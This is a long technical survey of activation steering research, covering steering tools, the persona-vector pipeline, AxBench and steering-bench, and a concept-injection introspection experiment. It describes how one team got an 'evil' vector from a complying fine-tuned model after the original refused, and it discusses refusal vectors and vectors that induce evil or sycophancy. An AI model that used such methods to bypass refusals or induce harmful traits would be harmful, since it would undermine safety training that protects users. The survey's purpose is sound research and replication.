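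PCA beat the difference in means by almost six points when Llama answered multiple-choice questions, contrary to the general pattern in the survey by Wehner and colleagues. It's hard to learn much from this exception because EasySteer has two PCA variants and the paper doesn't identify which one produced the result. The paper also gives no layers or strengths for these runs, so anyone repeating them has to look for the settings in the repository.

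### Overthinking: shorter answers under a token limit

The second experiment applied SEAL, an existing method for making reasoning models less long-winded. From 1,000 MATH training problems, Xu and colleagues extracted three vectors, for carrying out a reasoning step (execution), checking earlier work (reflection) and switching approach (transition). They strengthened execution and suppressed the other two at the boundaries between reasoning steps. They tested two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems.

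| Model and test | Accuracy without / with SEAL | Average tokens without / with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.6 / 82.3 | 2,435 / 1,460 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 70.8 / 78.4 | 3,966 / 3,075 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.3 / 88.5 | 793 / 688 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 86.6 / 88.2 | 3,097 / 2,577 |

Answers became shorter in all four cases. Accuracy rose in three and fell by 1.8 points for the 7B model on GSM8K, so "maintaining solution quality" is slightly generous. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and an unsteered model still checking its work at that point is cut off before it answers. Steering could therefore raise accuracy just by helping the model finish in time. The largest accuracy gain came where unsteered answers were longest, which fits this explanation. Rerunning the test with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

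The paper's example code gives enough detail to show what a second team would need. It adds the vectors at layer 20 with strengths of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, whenever the model generates the token for a blank line:

$$h' = h + 0.5\,v_{\text{execution}} - 0.5\,v_{\text{reflection}} - 0.5\,v_{\text{transition}}.$$

All three additions happen at the same place, so one vector calculated in advance would have the same effect in a tool that accepts only one. For the trigger, the code looks up a single vocabulary entry, the blank line, but Qwen tokenisers can merge a full stop and the blank line after it into one token, and the trigger would miss those boundaries. Xu and colleagues call the code illustrative, so their actual runs may have used a longer list of trigger tokens.

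### Moving a vector from one engine to another

EasySteer's example loads its vectors from GGUF files, the format that repeng exports. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in designed to use vectors built outside vLLM, for example in Transformers. Users write a configuration file that gives the steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector. A result from Transformers carries over to vLLM only if a label such as "layer 20" refers to the same activation in both programs.

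vLLM makes this harder because of how it stores the residual stream. According to *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual as separate tensors, and the full residual stream is their sum. Call the two parts $m$ and $r$. For plain steering, it doesn't matter which part receives the vector, since

$$(m + \alpha v) + r = m + (r + \alpha v) = h + \alpha v.$$

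Extraction requires the sum $m + r$. If the average difference between positive and negative prompts is (0, 1) in $m$ and (3, 0) in $r$, the correct vector is (3, 1). A script that reads only $m$ gets (0, 1), which is about 72 degrees away. Methods such as LoReFT, whose change depends on the activation, also need the sum.

The hook in the sample vLLM code from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes only the first item of the layer's output. If the layer returns the residual stream as two separate parts, the hook misses one of them. It then saves the last row of the table, which is the right token for a single short prompt, but with several prompts in the batch it would save the last token of just one. EasySteer's wrapper can handle different output formats, but Xu and colleagues don't specify whether its capture module adds the two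 parts together.

Layer numbers are another likely source of error. EasySteer changes a layer's output, so a vector read from a layer's input needs a different layer number. The paper's formulas count layers from 1, but the example code just specifies layer 20, which could be the twentieth or the twenty-first. A mistake of one layer probably wouldn't be noticeable in the steered text.

Another difference is that repeng steers every token, including the user's question, whereas the SEAL example steers only chosen tokens during generation. Loading a repeng vector into EasySteer and selecting the generation stage therefore leaves both the whole prompt and the choice of the answer's first token unsteered.

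When two requests start with the same text, vLLM's prefix caching can reuse the first request's stored results for that text. If the first request's prompt was steered and the second request is meant to be a baseline, the baseline may inherit some of the steering. Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation of OrigaMI, which doesn't support different interventions on requests that share a cached beginning. Xu and colleagues don't discuss it for EasySteer. Turning prefix caching off is the safe choice for an experiment.

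No published test seems to apply the same nonzero vector in both Transformers and vLLM and compare the results. Blum and colleagues came closest. They confirmed that OrigaMI's output matched ordinary vLLM token for token with no intervention running, and that a known refusal vector had its intended effect. *VERS* reports audits showing that its injections happened at the right tokens.

A researcher could run this test with little effort by feeding the same token IDs to both engines and comparing the activations at each layer by cosine similarity and length. If layer 20 in one engine matches layer 19 in the other, the numbering is off by one. A poor match at every layer suggests a missing residual. The researcher could then add the same vector in both engines and compare the next-token probabilities. Comparing full answers is less useful because the engines round numbers slightly differently,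 and one changed word can alter the rest of the text.

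## Persona vectors: a pipeline that writes its own contrast prompts

With the tools described so far, users write the contrast prompts themselves or assemble them from ready-made parts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a pipeline in which the user describes a character trait in ordinary language and a language model writes the prompts. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the pipeline on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

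Other groups have since applied the pipeline, or a close variant, to more than a dozen open-weight models. Most of these groups changed something, either by choice or because they had to.

### From a description to a vector

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, set out the original procedure before describing their own simpler version:

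1. A commercial language model reads the trait description and writes five pairs of system messages, 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One message in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. Half the questions are for extraction and half for testing.
2. The open-weight model answers the extraction questions under every system message, ten times each, with random sampling.
3. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the code discards answers that don't match their system message, such as a kind answer to an evil instruction.
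4. The code averages the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference in means between the two sides.

If answer $x$ has $T_x$ tokens, step 4 first computes

$$\bar h_l(x) = \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{i=1}^{T_x} h_{l,i}(x)$$

and then averages $\bar h_l$ over the answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. A script that pooled all the tokens would favour long answers. If a 10-token answer has an average activation of 0 and a 190-token answer has an average of 2, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 1.9.

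The judge therefore helps determine the vector itself, before anyone tests it. Suppose the activations for answers without the trait average (0, 0). Of ten answers to an evil instruction, six comply and have an average activation of (2, 0), while four refuse and average (0, 1). If the judge filters out the refusals, the vector is (2, 0). Averaging all ten answers instead gives (1.2, 0.4), which is 37 per cent shorter and points about 18 degrees away.

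### Three vectors for each trait

The code saves three versions of each trait's vector. The README of *multi persona dynamics*, a project derived from it, lists the files:

- `prompt_avg_diff` averages over the tokens of the prompt. The prompt includes the system message, so this vector directly reflects the wording of the instructions.
- `response_avg_diff` averages over the tokens of the answer. The README marks it as the one used in the paper.
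- `prompt_last_diff` uses only the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the instruction and the question but has written nothing.

All three files have one row per layer and one column per dimension, so a steering script accepts any of them without an error. A report that gives only "the sycophancy persona vector at layer 20" could refer to any of the three. The row number for a given layer also depends on whether the file includes the input embedding.

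Random sampling affects the response average much more than the other two. A model's activations at the prompt depend only on the prompt, so all ten answers to the same question share them. Sampling can change the two prompt vectors only by changing how many answers to each question survive the filter. The response average also depends on the words the model writes, which makes it the hardest of the three to reproduce exactly. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, Chen's team chose the response average after testing it against the prompt-token alternatives.

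Other projects use a different set of token positions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last prompt token, the first generated token and the response average, so "we tried all three positions" is also ambiguous. For monitoring, researchers must also choose where to measure the vector. Anthropic found that activations shifted towards the evil vector before the model began an evil answer. A report on that kind of monitoring needs to give both the extraction position and the measurement position.

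### Choosing the layer

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team chose layers by steering at every fourth one and comparing the results. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 worked best for every trait except hallucination, for which they used layer 16. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 16 throughout. Testing only every fourth layer can miss the best one by a layer or two.

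In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for ten personality traits, such as outgoing, careless and calm. At a strength of 1, the average trait score on a scale of 0 to 100 was 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Much of that peak comes from the carelessness vector, which scored 84.4 at layer 20 but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Someone who used layer 15 or 25 could easily conclude that the vector doesn't work. As with contrastive activation addition, though, the best layer might have been different at another strength.

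The best layer differs from model to model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that layer 20 was most often best in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they tried five layers at six strengths, which took about 9.6 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B. Because the search takes so long, people will be tempted to copy a layer from an earlier paper.

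### How well the vectors steer

Anthropic illustrates steering with sample answers, in which the model starts talking about unethical acts, flattering the user or inventing facts. Feng and colleagues give scores for their personality traits at several strengths, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These are six of the ten:

| Trait | Strength −1 | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
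| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The scores appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, since those at strength 1 are all within two points of the scores from the layer search. If the vector keeps its original length, strength 1 shifts an activation by the average difference between activations for answers with and without the trait. That was enough to induce carelessness, but inducing nervousness took twice the strength. Self-interest scores barely changed, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training, and dependability scores were already near the top of the scale.

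Zeng and colleagues found the same unevenness across 53 traits. They labelled a trait steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering raised the score by at least 10 points, averaged over the layers they tried. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits qualified, and in gpt-oss-20b, 18 did. Most of the others were already strong without steering. They didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

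A high trait score can also come with incoherent text. Izawa and colleagues measured the highest trait score Qwen2.5-7B could reach while its coherence stayed above a minimum, with both scored out of 100. They then averaged the results over minimums from 80 upwards. Adding vectors to the residual stream after the MLP gave averages of only 14.3 for evil, 22.7 for sycophancy and 17.8 for humour. Steering just three attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) raised the humour average to 60.7.

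MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5 per cent for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Anthropic did see MMLU scores degrade, but in models it had first fine-tuned to show a bad trait and then steered away from it.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a persona vector changes what a model does as well as how it describes itself. They built a risk-taking vector for each of four models and had the models play two games of chance, turning over cards and inflating a balloon. The vector raised the models' self-ratings on a personality questionnaire but had no clear effect in either game compared with random vectors. The study used a simplified version of the pipeline and spread the vector over several layers, so the original method might work better. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer a change in behaviour from trait scores, because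 judges base those scores on what a model says.

### What others had to change

The most serious obstacle was that gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers when the system message contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples for the subtraction. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available fine-tuned version of the model that complied, and added it to the original. The average evil score reached 61.6 at layer 14 with a strength of 2.5. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. Anyone repeating this needs to know which fine-tuned model the vector came from, as well as which model was steered.

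Base models need different generation settings. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied the pipeline to OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. These models don't reliably end their answers, so the paper capped each answer at 64 tokens and used a repetition penalty of 1.1. The filter kept only answers that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence. A vector from the first 64 tokens may differ from one averaged over a full answer, especially if the trait fades later in the answer.

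Kocielnik and colleagues made the pipeline cheaper and more predictable by removing the random sampling and the need for commercial models. They used fixed templates for the system messages and 12 fixed questions. For each combination, they generated one answer of up to 160 tokens, always taking the most probable next token, and they did not use a judge to filter the answers. However, the team had written the questions for general personality traits, and three of them concerned planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. The cautious answers therefore sounded organised and the risk-seeking ones spontaneous, which mixed conscientiousness into the contrast. Without a filter, the average also included answers in which a model said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

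Studies also differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Izawa and colleagues added it only at the answer tokens, and the sample code in *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (2025) does the same. Zeng and colleagues added it on every forward pass, which would normally include the pass that processes the prompt.

### What the released prompts settle

The contrast prompts for the traits that Chen's team studied are in a public repository, so nobody has to generate them again. Izawa and colleagues reused the prompts for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour, and had GPT-5 write new ones for two other traits. Their evil prompts begin with an extra line, "You are a Evil assistant", and the opposing prompts begin with "You are a helpful assistant". Copying the five pairs without those lines would produce a different contrast, and the "Evil" line alone might trigger refusals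 on a model like gpt-oss-20b.

For a new trait, the model that writes the prompts makes a measurable difference. Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for Llama-3-8B with prompts from four different writers and scored the steered model on PersonalityBench, a personality test for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prompts led to a score of 9.60, and those from three Qwen2.5 models to 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93, in order of size. Activation addition scored 8.20, so nearly half of the pipeline's advantage over it disappeared with the smallest writer. (The paper calls that writer Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct. No such model exists, and it was probably the 1.5B version.)

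Descriptions of the pipeline also differ on how many answers it uses. Ten system messages and 20 extraction questions make 200 combinations. Kocielnik and colleagues describe ten answers per combination, or 2,000 in total, but Izawa and colleagues give a total of 200. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used Claude Haiku 3.5 to write prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, reports 400. Ten times as many answers per combination would cut the noise from random sampling to about a third, so researchers should report how many answers they generated and how many passed the filter.

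The judge is harder to replace than the prompts. Chen's team used GPT-4.1-mini, which only OpenAI can run, so naming the exact version helps only while OpenAI offers it. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download and keep. It produced curves similar to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, though it graded its own answers in part of the study. Similar average scores aren't enough for extraction, because the filter accepts or rejects individual answers, and two judges with the same average may keep different ones.

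Publishing the answers that passed the filter would avoid most of these problems. A second team could run the fixed text through the same model and recover the vector almost exactly, without sampling answers or using a prompt writer or judge. Kocielnik and colleagues plan to release all 120 answers per model. Zeng and colleagues won't publish the evil vector or the answers behind it because of the risk of misuse, but they may share such material with reviewers or researchers who request it. Without that access, a second team would have to generate its own evil answers.

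## AxBench and steering-bench: comparing methods under one protocol

Most steering methods were first tested in ways their inventors chose, so the published scores are hard to compare. Two projects each tested many concepts with a single procedure. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets, in a benchmark known as steering-bench. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, on hundreds of concepts. Both found concept vectors less dependable than earlier demonstrations had suggested.

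### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues took most of their datasets from the same collection of evaluation questions that Panickssery and colleagues had used, which covers topics from corrigibility to religion and music. The questions keep their A/B format, and in many datasets the two answers are "Yes" and "No". They randomised which letter matched the trait, made the vector from 40 per cent of each dataset, chose the layer on 10 per cent and tested on the rest. The main models were Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, steered at layer 21.

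The score starts from logits, the raw numbers a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For one question, let

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{answer with the trait}) - \text{logit}(\text{answer without it}).$$

The team measured $m$ at seven strengths $\lambda$, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. The strengths add up to zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is simply

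$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\lambda} \lambda\, m(\lambda).$$

A dataset's steerability is the average of the slopes for its questions. If one question has a slope of 2 and another has −1, the average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the vector steered the model the wrong way on the second question.

Panickssery and colleagues reported average probabilities, and a given change in logits moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise of one logit takes the probability of an answer from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 95 to only 98 per cent. Both rises count equally towards steerability. Steerability can also be positive when steering never changes the answer. If $m$ rises from −6 to −3, for example, the slope is positive, but the model still gives the other letter a higher probability at every strength.

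### Questions that move the wrong way

In several of the 40 datasets, the vector pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. On a corrigibility dataset, the slopes formed one broad cluster around a high value. On the myopic-reward dataset, which tests a preference for small immediate rewards, they formed two widely separated clusters. For some other traits, the typical slope was close to zero.

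The answer format accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Depending on the dataset, the same vector worked better on questions whose target answer was B or on those whose target was A. It also tended to work better when the target was "Yes". A model's general bias toward one letter doesn't explain these differences, because it adds the same constant to $m$ at every strength, and since the strengths add up to zero, the constant drops out of the slope. Balancing the letters in the training data didn't prevent the differences either.

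A poor choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause, because when the team repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same in almost all of them. The two models also largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the questions or the traits than from anything peculiar to one model.

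### Changing the prompt around the question

Tan and colleagues tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added sentences, either in the system message or before the question, that told the model to have the trait or not to have it. They also rescaled the vectors to a common length so that a vector wouldn't seem better just because it was longer.

Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both, though this relationship was weak. It is inconvenient for users, who mostly want a vector to make the model do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

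One of the published prompts seems to be reversed. For the dataset on the belief that AI is *not* an existential threat, the "positive" sentence contains the claim that AI systems very likely are one. A single dataset won't change the overall pattern, but anyone reusing the prompts should check each one against its dataset.

### How AxBench makes its data

AxBench tests methods on free text. Wu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each, and drew 500 concepts for each of the four pairs of model and layer. The concepts come from labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features found by sparse autoencoders. Many are narrow, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment".

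Each concept has 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. In the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered instructions while working the concept into its answers. In the negative examples, which all concepts share, the Gemma model answered other instructions normally. A difference in means from this data therefore includes both the concept and whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. For programming concepts, it also includes the difference between code and the general mix of text, code and mathematics.

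The detection task tests whether a method can pick out new texts that contain the concept. Some of the texts without it are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a river bank when the concept is banking. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Each method scores single tokens, and the paper gives two rules for combining these into a score for the whole text. It uses the maximum in the description of the benchmark but the mean in the results, so anyone who rebuilds the test has to check the code.

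### How AxBench scores steering

For steering, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, in at most 128 tokens, at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer about the right topic in perfect English scores nothing if the concept is missing. The relevance rating covers only the topic, so a wrong answer can still get full marks.

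Wu and colleagues picked the best strength for each method and concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. The strengths are multiples of the largest activation along the vector in the detection data, which puts most methods on a similar scale. Wu and colleagues sampled text without a repetition penalty, whereas the demonstrations by Vogel and by Turner and colleagues used one. They argue that leaving it out is closer to normal use, and found that sampling settings could raise or lower the scores.

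### Prompting first, concept vectors far behind

These are averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
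| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised additive vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Each answer scores either zero or between 1 and 2. An average of 0.239 therefore means that only 12 to 24 per cent of the answers steered with the difference in means scored above zero. For prompting, at least 45 per cent did.

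The low PCA scores don't show that the PCA methods in repeng or Dialz work poorly, because those tools use a different procedure. In one version, Wu and colleagues ran PCA on only the positive examples after subtracting their mean. Subtracting the mean removes what the examples share, which probably includes the concept itself. The other version, which they present as the method of *Representation Engineering*, pairs activations at random, so about half of the pairs don't contrast the concept. Matched contrast prompts could do much better.

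Scores also depended heavily on the layer. Difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20 of the smaller model, and 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31 of the larger one. The team chose these layers because sparse autoencoders were available for them, not because concept vectors work best there. Searching over layers might narrow the gap to prompting, but it seems very unlikely to close the 0.75-point gap in the larger model.

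### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe nearly tops the detection ranking and is second to last in steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is $h = (c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $n$ is noise that affects both numbers. The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, since

$$h \cdot (1, -1) = (c + n) - n = c.$$

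The concept changes only the first number, so the vector to add is (1, 0), which is also the difference in means if the noise averages out. The probe's direction, (1, −1), uses the second number to cancel noise. This helps with detecting the concept but not with steering, because adding (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

The sparse autoencoder results fit this account. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected each concept in the training data, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

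The example doesn't explain why the difference in means also fell so far in the ranking. A steered answer has to score well on three ratings at once, and for every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The benchmark may also have favoured detection, because the team tuned the training settings of several methods on detection scores only.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive examples more probable when added. Its steering score was more than double that of the difference in means. In the smaller model at layer 10, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.698 for prompting.

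The supervised additive vector came last, so training for steering isn't enough by itself. The same kind of vector had been competitive in EasySteer's multiple-choice tests, and scaling may explain its poor result here. It is the only vector in the benchmark that keeps its trained length, and the benchmark multiplies it by its largest activation, which grows with that length. Doubling the length would therefore quadruple the change to the model, and the 14 strengths may miss the useful range.

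Wu and colleagues also tried moving directions between models. They learned a linear map from the smaller model's activation space to the larger one's, using vectors for other concepts, and applied it to the ReFT-r1 vectors. The mapped vectors scored 0.541 in the larger model, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained there. A second team working on a different model may therefore be able to map the first team's vector into that model and compare it with their own, although learning the map took thousands of matched vectors.

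### A reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels partly explain the sparse autoencoders' low scores. Language models wrote the labels from examples of text that activates each feature, and a label can describe those texts without describing what the feature makes the model write. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with tags that users had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their program matches a feature to a tag if the feature is active in posts with the tag and inactive elsewhere, then keeps the best 50 matches.

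With these labels, features in the larger Gemma model steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several forums. Prompting was still ahead, and it also improved, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label. Easier concepts therefore account for some of the gain, but not all of it, because the selected features also beat random ones when both kept their old labels.

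AxBench tests sparse autoencoders on a random list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the features that match a tag well. Their result shows that some features are good steering vectors, but a user who needs a vector for a particular concept may not find it among them.

They also fixed the feature's activation at a chosen value instead of adding its vector, used different layers, and tested 20 instructions per feature. To check the effect of these changes, they ran 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's. This partial replication suggests that the choice of features and labels mattered more than the other changes. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose it separately for each concept, so the two studies may not differ on this point.

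Some of the missing points may come from the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the label closely but got a concept rating of 0. One of AxBench's examples also has odd ratings. The paper presents a steered answer about picnics and laughter as irrelevant to a question about natural selection, but the answer has the top rating for relevance and 0 for the cheerful concept it is full of. Its three ratings are the same as those of the previous example, so this may be a copying error.

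### Predicting which vectors will fail

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs in the activations that steering would be unreliable. The thesis, widely available since February 2026, uses 36 of the steering-bench datasets and the same Llama model, layer and method.

The first warning sign is disagreement among the contrast pairs. For each pair, Braun measured the cosine between its difference $d_k$ and the finished vector $v$. The average,

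$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \cos(d_k, v),$$

is high if the pairs all point the same way. The differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 3) from the first section have the mean (3, 1) and an average cosine of 0.90. The differences (3, 9), (3, −9) and (3, 3) have exactly the same mean, but their average cosine is only 0.50, and the second pair is at a right angle to the vector. The two datasets produce identical vectors, so nobody could tell from the vector alone that the second rests on much weaker agreement. Datasets with higher agreement were more reliably steerable.

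The other sign is the overlap between the positive and negative activations. Braun projected both sets onto the line through their means and found that steering was more reliable when they were better separated. A script can compute both measures from the activations it has already recorded to make the vector, so reporting them takes almost no extra work.

Braun also used seven types of prompt to make vectors for the same traits. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Two teams can therefore get similarly good steering from vectors that don't match.

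Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to represent the behaviour. This is reasonable, but pairs can also give different directions because the questions are badly written or because a dataset mixes several traits under one name.

### Other methods on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on which nobody had tried them before. None of the three uses ordinary concept vectors, but the original studies had the same weakness of covering only a few models.

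Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, for example, the model continues the pattern. The function vector method sums the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts and adds the resulting vector to the activations for a prompt without examples. The task vector method copies an activation from a prompt with examples and substitutes it for the activation in the new prompt. The table shows how often, across all combinations of model and task, each method recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

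| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

After a search over the number of attention heads and the strength, 52 per cent of combinations reached 90 per cent, up from 20, so copied settings caused a good part of the apparent failure. On country capitals, for example, the function vector in one Mistral model had no effect until it included 128 heads, whereas about ten had been enough in the model from the original study. The search results are somewhat inflated, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best score on the same 50 word pairs they used for testing. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never recovered half of the accuracy.

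Changes between versions of the Hugging Face library also prevented task-vector tests on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction of the next word with a prediction read from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen in between. The original paper reported that DoLa raised the first Llama 7B model's score on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.64, on a measure of how much weight the model gives to the correct answers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original scoring had left out a softmax, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities. Without it, summing the scores of an answer's tokens can favour or penalise long answers. With the softmax restored, the score was 0.52, so about half of the gain disappeared. Most of the other models they tried gained little or nothing.

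### Three reasons why a repetition can fail

A second team that repeats a published steering experiment may find that the model's behaviour hardly changes. The team may have used a different vector or measured the behaviour differently, or the concept may not correspond to one direction in that model.

Comparing the two vectors directly would show whether they differ, but none of the studies in this section compared its vectors with those from an original paper.

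The DoLa correction is the clearest evidence here that a difference in evaluation can change results, since only the scoring changed. For concept vectors, the biggest scoring choice is between answer letters and free text. Tan and colleagues chose letters because free text is hard to score objectively, and they relied on earlier findings that the two usually agree. However, the two disagreed for the refusal vector of Panickssery and colleagues. The low AxBench scores therefore don't contradict the original results for contrastive activation addition, which came from different models, different kinds of concept and, largely, a different kind of test. A team could isolate the effect of scoring by running both tests on the same vectors.

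The third explanation is the hardest to establish. The anti-steerable questions seem to offer some support, since the vector and the scoring were the same for every question in a dataset, but some of the reversals came from the answer format, and the rest could reflect a badly made dataset. Braun's measures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on scoring the model's output, but they also can't distinguish a complicated concept from messy data.

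Another AxBench result counts against this explanation. ReFT-r1 steers by adding a single direction, as the difference in means does, but it scored more than twice as high on the same concepts. For many of those concepts, a good direction existed that averaging had missed. To attribute a steering failure to the concept itself, a team would have to show that a trained direction also fails and that a method with several directions succeeds under the same scoring. LoReFT, which uses several directions, did beat ReFT-r1 in AxBench, but it also seems to have intervened at four layers instead of one, so its lead may have nothing to do with the number of directions.

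## Repeating Anthropic's concept-injection experiment on open-weight models

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would notice being steered. He added a concept vector to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about. In about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and named the concept. In 100 trials without a vector, it never reported an injected thought. Lindsey calls this a functional kind of introspective awareness, stresses that it is unreliable, and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

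Claude's weights are closed, so nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment or obtain the original vectors. Since the work appeared in October 2025, several other groups have rebuilt the experiment on open-weight models. Their headline figures range from 0.3 to 54 per cent.

### The experiment on Claude

Lindsey took 50 words, including "bread", "secrecy" and "volcanoes". For each word $c$, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the residual stream just before the answer, at the colon in "Assistant:". He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with 100 other words $w_k$:

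$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} h(w_k).$$

This is a difference in means with only one prompt on the positive side. The subtraction removes what all such requests share, but incidental features of that one prompt, such as the number of tokens in the word, do not average out.

If another team's average over the baseline words differs from the original, all 50 of its concept vectors shift by the same amount in the same direction. If that shift makes the model more likely to answer yes, it will do so for every concept. The main text describes the baseline only as other random words, which a reader could take to mean the other 49 test words. The appendix gives the actual list of 100 words, of which 99 are different because "butterflies" appears twice.

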